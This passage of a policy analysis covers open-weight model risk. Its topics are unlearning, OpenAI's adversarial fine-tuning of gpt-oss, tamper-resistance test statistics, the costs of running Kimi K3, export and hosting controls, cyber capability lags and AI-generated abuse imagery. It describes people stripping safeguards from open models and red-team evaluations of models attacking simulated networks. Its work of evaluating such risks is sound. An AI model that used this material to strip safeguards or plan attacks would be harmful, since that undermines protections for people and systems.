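They tested durability by trying to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a much larger attempt would partly succeed. They measured how well the models predicted text, not their performance on real tasks, and do not know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with useful knowledge for any method to separate.

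For an open-weight release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. Switching them off would not work, since users could switch them on again. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting modules for this purpose but did not test it. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called the research promising, though it has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

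### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A developer can also ask how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. The safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute recommends testing this. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the team rates a range of techniques and puts two among the most important: curating training data, and audits in which testers can modify the model itself. It rates current attempts to make models resist retraining much lower. It considers separate filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and calls withholding the weights of a high-risk model a strong defence. The team describes its ratings as best guesses, and some of its members worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

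Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the kind of test the institute recommends. Wallace and colleagues made private versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, then trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

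They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared them with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
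| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking competition problems | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both failed every one unless given hints | Not tested |

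Under OpenAI's internal threshold, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. This finding and the small margin over existing open models contributed to the decision to release.

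This was a more demanding test than measuring how often the published version refuses requests, which is what developers of earlier open models had reported. It could still have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that restoring the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have improved its performance. In cybersecurity, most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. Better software around the model might compensate for some of these, and anyone can add such software to gpt-oss years after its release.

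### What a finite test can show

Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user a new classifier, but a developer cannot update safeguards in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Those safeguards have to withstand techniques that people invent after the release, running on hardware that keeps getting cheaper.

An open-weight model's safeguards have to withstand everyone who tries to remove them, because a person who succeeds can publish the modified model for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. They accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make removing them difficult.

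Suppose that a defence survives a test as large as the one in *TamperBench*, which made 360 attempts on each model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 360 fail is (1 − p)^360. That chance drops below 5% when p is more than about 0.83%, so the test is good evidence against success rates above that level, but not against lower ones. At a success rate of 0.8%, the chance of surviving another 1,000 attempts would be

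0.992^1000 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

Testers would have to see about 4,300 attempts in a row fail to be 95% confident that a defence has at least an even chance of surviving 1,000 attempts. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that later attackers will use the same methods as the testers and learn nothing from earlier failures.

One successful attack in such tests proves that people can break a safeguard, while repeated failures show only that certain methods did not work within a certain budget. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang (2026), who quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify before testing which attackers they have in mind, including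 their skills, money and time. A developer could then state that a safeguard should stop, for example, a lone novice with a month to work on it, and others could check that claim.

A safeguard can be worth having even if it can be broken. Rosati and colleagues exclude from their analysis attackers who could train an equivalent model from scratch or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. These attackers have no need to break the safeguard. Once removing a safeguard costs as much as building an equivalent model, strengthening the safeguard further gains nothing, and the cost of building an equivalent falls as other developers catch up.

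## Controls that remain: hardware, hosting and export law

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Everyone else has to rent computers or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and both kinds of provider can check who their customers are. Governments can also regulate the sale of chips and cloud services. None of these controls requires recalling the released weights, but all of them weaken as models small enough for ordinary computers catch up with larger ones in capability.

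### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the processors doing the arithmetic. The memory required is the number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

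Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator (a processor built for work such as AI), has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 18 H100s. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and need 35 H100s.

Moonshot AI publishes K3 in 4-bit form, and the full 1.56-terabyte download needs 20 H100s rather than 18. According to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", of which 16 run for any given token, so it computes with only 104 billion parameters at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so they all have to stay in memory.

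Hyperstack used 32 H100s, in four machines of eight chips each. Its method gives every chip an equal share of each layer, so the number of chips must divide evenly into both the layer's 96 attention heads (units that work in parallel) and its width of 7,168 numbers. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do, and 16 H100s cannot hold the weights, which left 32. The loaded weights took up about 60 gigabytes on each chip. Working memory, which includes the model's record of the text it is processing, took about 7 gigabytes more, and 10 remained free.

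Fewer chips are enough if each has more memory. AMD lists its MI355X at 288 gigabytes, and eight of them in a single machine can hold K3. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, but GMI Cloud, another rental company, says this is for commercial services. Someone running the model only for themselves needs far fewer.

### What the hardware costs to rent

Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or $2 each. This was a "spot" price, for spare capacity that the company can take back when it needs it. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, gives a range of about $2 to $12 for an H100 without that condition, and cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon's prepaid rate is $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which was last updated in October 2026. At these prices, running K3 on 32 H100s would cost:

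| Price used | One H100 for an hour | 32 for an hour | 32 for a day | 32 for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperstack, spot | $2.00 | $64 | $1,536 | $46,080 |
| Market median | $3.39 | $108 | $2,604 | $78,106 |
| Amazon, prepaid | $5.97 | $191 | $4,585 | $137,549 |

For most purposes, using K3 through a host is much cheaper than renting the hardware. GMI Cloud gives the price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so $64 buys more than 4 million output tokens. Renting the hardware makes sense for people with a very large workload, or for those who do not want a host to see their requests, including hospitals with confidential records and people planning a crime.

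### Who the cost shuts out

These prices are too high for a hobbyist who wants to run K3 every day, but a small company, a university department or a criminal group with a few thousand dollars to spend could afford them. Setup is also quick. Hyperstack downloaded the model in about 32 minutes, and K3 was ready to use eleven minutes after the software started. The work takes skill, but Hyperstack has published instructions.

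Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because these models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain. The rental prices suggest that more actors have the necessary resources than that description implies, at least for running a model as published.

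A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), interviewed for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), argued that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. The engineer reasoned that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, the one actor with enough, already has stronger models.

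This argument comes from a company that publishes such models, and it is about one country's national security. It is fairly convincing for harms that require many copies of a model running at once, such as flooding a country with propaganda, but weaker when a single copy can do serious damage. According to TechInformed, US and UK government evaluators asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $1,500 at the hosted price, even if all of them were output tokens.

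The network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended, so the result does not show how K3 would do against a real company. The leading US models also did much better, averaging 28.5 steps, though the evaluators had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. But the test shows that attempting this kind of attack requires neither a national computing budget nor many copies of the model.

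### How the barrier falls

K3 will always need about as much memory as it does now, unless someone compresses it further. The hardware barrier falls mainly because developers fit similar ability into smaller models. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each. To fit on that card, a model would have to match K3's ability with less than a fortieth of its parameters.

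The research organisation Epoch AI has measured how long this kind of shrinking takes. It found that open-weight models that can run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data on these small models run only to August 2025. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's own index.

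If the 2025 figure still holds, a gaming computer should match K3, which appeared in July 2026, by about July 2027. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running AI on one's own hardware, Osman (2026) predicted slower progress, with a single RTX 5090 taking roughly 18 months to match GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that did worse than K3 in the cyberattack test.

More recent results from laptops suggest that small models have kept improving. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracked the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on a combined index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The 2026 model fits only in heavily compressed form, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* found that the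 best model for such a laptop had 72 billion parameters in September 2024 and 27 billion in April 2026. The newer model scored 86 on a test of knowledge and reasoning, up from 71, and ran almost three times as fast.

Distillation accounts for part of this progress. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into much smaller models. Epoch AI's data include one from May 2025 with 8 billion parameters, which would take up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 61% on a set of difficult science questions, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model, had scored seven months earlier. But o3, released a month before the distilled model, scored 83%.

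Only older chips have become cheaper to rent, so falling hardware prices have done less than one might expect to make open models easier to run. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median price of the newest accelerators rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the generation that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, reports that H100 rental prices were up 40%, partly because of demand from people running open models.

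But newer chips can still make a large model cheaper to run, because the model fits on fewer of them. At Sarı's median prices, eight of the newest chips would cost about $44 an hour, compared with $108 for 32 H100s. The real saving is probably smaller, since the median for new chips includes the RTX 5090, which has far too little memory for this job.

### What hosting companies can control

The larger a model is, the more its users depend on companies that can refuse to serve them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Tse and colleagues regard these firms and the platforms that distribute weights as the main places where identity checks and monitoring are still possible.

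How much a company can see of a model's use depends on the service it provides. A firm that runs K3 for its customers has the same controls over them as Moonshot AI has over its own customers. A firm that rents out bare machines knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but the customer chooses the software and the firm normally doesn't see the prompts. It could ask why someone wants 32 H100s, but many ordinary businesses rent that many. A distribution platform such as Hugging Face knows even less about use, because its involvement ends with the download.

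If one host bans a customer, that customer can try another of the 75 providers in Sarı's index, unless the providers share information or follow common rules. Those rules may not apply to hosts in other countries. A host's checks can still stop people who have neither the money nor the skill to run K3 themselves, but those people will no longer need a host once a model of similar ability fits on a gaming card.

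### What licences can control

A licence can give a developer some influence over hosts. Under Moonshot AI's K3 licence, companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement once their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison notes that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required only that large products display the model's name.

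Moonshot AI could use these agreements to require hosts to monitor for misuse, or to stop offering K3 if it proved dangerous. The known terms mostly protect its business. For example, Databricks forbids its customers to use the Kimi models it offers, or their outputs, to build competing AI systems. A safety condition could pass from developer to host to customer in the same way.

Licences have little effect on people who run a model privately. TechInformed reports that the K3 licence exempts internal use from its conditions on hosting and branding, and a criminal would ignore a stricter licence. Modified versions uploaded to the main platforms also do not reliably keep the original model's limits on use, according to Tse and colleagues.

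### Where export controls can still act

After publication, export controls can work "only at the right chokepoints", as Khawam puts it, and the weights are not a promising one. In January 2025 the US government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. It exempted published weights, so developers could have avoided the requirement by publishing, which they could not reverse. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights once they are public.

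Governments have more control over chips and data centres than over released weights, since users cannot copy a chip. Export controls on chips mainly aim to slow foreign developers, but they can also make it harder for people abroad to run the largest open-weight models. To be effective, they must also cover rented chips, because someone in a restricted country can use chips in another country over the internet. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, says controls are already expanding to remote cloud services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports growing interest in Congress in restricting such access. It also notes that in January 2026 the US government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which made the purpose of the controls less clear.

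These measures have little effect on domestic misuse, because an American who rents 32 H100s in Virginia to run K3 is not exporting anything. They also do nothing about models that run on computers people already own.

The US government might also be able to restrict access through the companies that host models. In its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export, though the underlying legal question is unsettled, according to Harvard Law Review. If Commerce sent a similar order to a US company hosting K3, the company could also object that the weights were already public.

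US export law has even less control over models that Chinese companies publish. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that state it. An article in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argued that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A ban on K3 would probably remove it from US hosts, so most Americans who cannot run it themselves would lose access. People with their own copy and enough hardware could keep using it.

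## How long after closed models the same capabilities become public

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers controls that model, but it cannot stop another developer from building an equally capable one and publishing its weights. The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. For models released since the start of 2025, estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months, depending on the capability, the test and which dates researchers compare.

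### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method starts with an open-weight model's score on some test. The researcher finds the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as well, and subtracts:

L = D − T

Here D is the date the open model's weights became public, T is the date the closed model came out, and L is the lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot AI's K3, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days before Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026. By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The four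 lags show no steady trend.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon published Ergo, the most capable US open-weight model, 175 days after closed models had reached the same level. The public got that level of ability sooner, because the open-weight K3.1 Pro had scored higher a month earlier. The lag for open models as a group depends only on the first one to reach a given level.

After an open model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the level of ability it had matched was 93 days old. Closed developers had that level to themselves for the first 64 of those days. It is not always clear whether a published estimate measures this period of exclusive access or the age of the best public ability.

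The lag also does not measure how much worse an open model is than the best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag of four months since January 2026 corresponded to a gap of 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

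L covers only gaps that have already closed. If closed models have an ability that no open model has matched, nobody can calculate its lag yet, and past lags may be a poor guide to how long the gap will last.

### AISI's study of hacking ability

For hacking, the lag is also the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can use the same ability without a host's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably held that position, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

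AISI first tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight required a specialist with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

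The other main test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that K3 later completed once. It requires a model to plan and carry out a long operation by itself, and AISI averaged ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

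In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag seems to have narrowed since, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A model that stalls partway through a network may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

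Price matters too, because an attacker can try more than once. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although each would be much less likely to get far.

AISI declined to predict whether the lag would stay this short. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023. The models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before those jumps.

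### The joint test of Kimi K3

K3 was the next candidate to catch up. On July 23, 2026, four days before its weights came out, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of the institutes' tests of K3 was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The early stages include reproducing a crash. The last stage, a "full exploit", is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading US models' average on ExploitBench as 76.2%. The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones.

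| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was clearly better than the previous best open-weight model but clearly worse than the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

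They called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted K3, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network was undefended, had a planted route through it, and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. One success in ten is also weak evidence of K3's true success rate. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to about 45%.

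The comparison also favours the US models because they ran without the external safeguards that their public versions have. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical difference between K3 and a leading US model is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and K3 may even be more useful.

The institutes did not convert these results into months, and the lag would depend heavily on which result is used. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a result the institute reported in April. K3's weights were public by the end of July, so the lag for completing the attack at least once was under four months. K3 had not caught up with closed models at completing the attack in most attempts or at producing full exploits on ExploitBench.

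### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the position in December 2026

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4. It met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights were on Hugging Face. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving K3 much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on the results.

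This raised some scores sharply in three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists results from Artificial Analysis, including a rise from 13% to 67% on a test of coding agents and from 41% to 64% on an index of security skills. The score on a set of hard physics problems rose only from 23% to 25%.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI also tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for K3. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth.

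Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December. The evidence on its hacking ability comes from its developer and from commercial testing, so it is hard to compare with the July results.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 16, is that open-weight models trail closed models in hacking by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model on Epoch's index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The estimate predates K3.1 Pro, so the lag may have shrunk since.

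Closed models have continued to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the same index. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every attempt at the network.

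### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the organisation's estimates by date. Together with the others, they give a wide spread:

| Source | Date | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
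| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 2 months at publication, 3 by December 3 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because open models really are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% against Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% on a general test of coding agents, but 38.1% against 63.3% on a scientific version of the test. An index that gives more weight to general coding will therefore show a shorter lag than one that gives more weight to science.

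Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. Models from 2023 all score near the bottom of a test designed for 2026 models, and their order is partly noise. If the test is old, the best models all score near the top, so an open model can appear to have caught up when it has not.

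Some of the disagreement comes from the dates. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for hacking is measured back from mid-October, but GLM-5.3 had been available since at least August 21, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it as one of the leading open models. The closed models that outscored it dated from April, so it was probably about four months behind when it came out. Measured from release, Epoch AI's result falls at the low end of AISI's range, and the two results do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

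Estimates of the lag also depend on elicitation, which means giving a model suitable tools, instructions and time to get its best performance. Testers who do this less well for open models than for closed ones will overestimate the lag. AISI suspects its own estimate is slightly too high for this reason.

If a developer tunes a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, the model will match closed models there sooner than in real work, so the benchmarks will understate the lag. In *Import AI 465*, Clark saw signs of this in K3, which scored very well but struck him as brittle. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of K3's developer, Moonshot AI, but an experiment at Epoch AI also suggests that open-weight models lag in real work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as building data tools and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models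 did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues, however, consider K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

Every estimate of the lag is uncertain because a closed developer may have a capability for months before outsiders can measure it. Raschka counts from the first publicly available model and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before it released Fable 5.1, the measured lag of two months was really four. Partial releases create the same uncertainty. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so some defenders could use its capabilities well before the public had access to anything similar.

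### Distillation and theft

A lag exists because other developers need time to reproduce what a closed model can do, but distillation can shorten it. A company buys ordinary access to a hosted model, sends it many requests, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. The hosted model's weights stay on its developer's servers, but if the company publishes its own model, much of the ability becomes public anyway. The 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 shows how much ability even a very small model can gain from distillation.

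In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, because the June shutdown meant that Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 launched. But a company can collect many answers in that time and use them late in training, so the accusation could still be true.

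The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 did so well on general tests and so poorly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of that skill. This does not establish that distillation took place, because a company that trained K3 independently and neglected hacking would have got similar scores. K3.1 Pro's progress also suggests that a developer can close much of the gap in other ways. Its exploit score more than doubled even though Moonshot AI had removed hacking material from its training, perhaps because finding and exploiting flaws depends largely on general coding skill.

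If The Decoder is right, safeguards on a hosted model both stop individual misuse and limit what a competitor can copy. The host can limit copying further by restricting use and closing suspicious accounts, but it has to catch the copying while it is happening because it cannot take back answers that customers have already saved.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the whole model without training anything, can run it without the host's filters, and might even have it before its official release. The LLaMA leak shows how quickly restricted weights can become public once they are outside the developer's control. But a government or criminal group that stole a leading model might keep it secret. The capability would then have spread to the people its developer wanted to exclude, and this would not appear in any measurement of the lag.

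These routes, together with ordinary competition, weaken the claim that publication is the decisive moment. Publication ends a developer's control over a model's weights, unless someone has already stolen them, but when a leading developer publishes, it mostly changes how soon the public gets the capability. If Anthropic had released the weights of Fable 5.1 at launch, the public would have had a model of about that level 64 days sooner than it did. The difference can be even smaller for a developer that is not in the lead. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot AI's own exploit test, above Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have kept little of that capability from the public.

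Releasing weights a few weeks earlier can still matter a great deal if defenders would have used that time. Publication also helps other developers catch up, since they can start from the published weights, as Microsoft's researchers did when they built WizardLM-2 on Mixtral. The lag stays short only while at least one developer near the frontier continues to publish. If Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.AI and their competitors all kept their best models on their own servers, as OpenAI did for years after GPT-2, companies could still copy one another's abilities through distillation, but the public would not get the weights.

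## Capabilities that can no longer be recalled

If the lag stays at a few months, public models will soon match most of what closed models can do today. That does not by itself put an ability beyond control, because the model may cost too much for the people likely to misuse it, or the companies that host it may be able to turn them away. The window for controlling a capability has closed once four conditions hold:

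- Public weights reach it: at least one downloadable model can do the task often enough to be useful.
- Safeguards do not prevent its use: the model complies, or people can get it to comply at little cost.
- Likely misusers can afford it: they can buy or rent the hardware, or pay a host.
- No remaining control takes it away: hosts, chip sellers and governments cannot in practice deny it to someone determined to use it.

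A single model has to meet all four conditions. The window stays open if one model is cheap but fails at the task and another is capable but nobody can afford it. Whether the window has closed also depends on who the misuser is, since a criminal group with a few thousand dollars can run a model like Kimi K3 but a teenager with a gaming computer cannot.

Below, a capability is "closed" if all four conditions hold, and "open" if no published model is known to reach it. It is "closing" if public models reach it only in part, if the evidence is incomplete, or if cost and hosting still keep some misusers out. The test covers only the ability itself, so people may still be able to prevent the harm from a closed capability.

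### Realistic images

In August 2022, after a leak had ended Stable Diffusion's short time as a hosted service, Stability AI officially released the model's weights. The model generated images from text and ran on a single consumer graphics card. That November, Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, but this did not affect the copies of earlier versions that people already had, and many users stayed with version 1.5.

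Some people adapted these models to make sexual images of real people and of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse imagery online, began monitoring AI in early 2023. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that IWF analysts found the first AI-made examples that spring, less than a year after Stable Diffusion came out. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have since become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images of children.

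How fast the problem is growing depends on what is counted. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a 154% rise in reports, each of which can contain many images. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) gives a rise of only 14% in the number of images and videos. The totals for all kinds of abuse imagery come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

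| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-made images and videos | About 7,040 (worked out from the 14% rise) | 8,029 |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |
| Confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 |

If the two years are comparable, the number of still images fell from about 7,030 to 4,586 while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. AI-made material is still a small part of the total. It appeared in about 0.16% of all confirmed reports in 2025, and AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

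These figures cover only what the IWF found and do not separate images made with open-weight models from those made with hosted apps. The data on sexual images of adults are even poorer. Bengio and colleagues consider this misuse well documented but say systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

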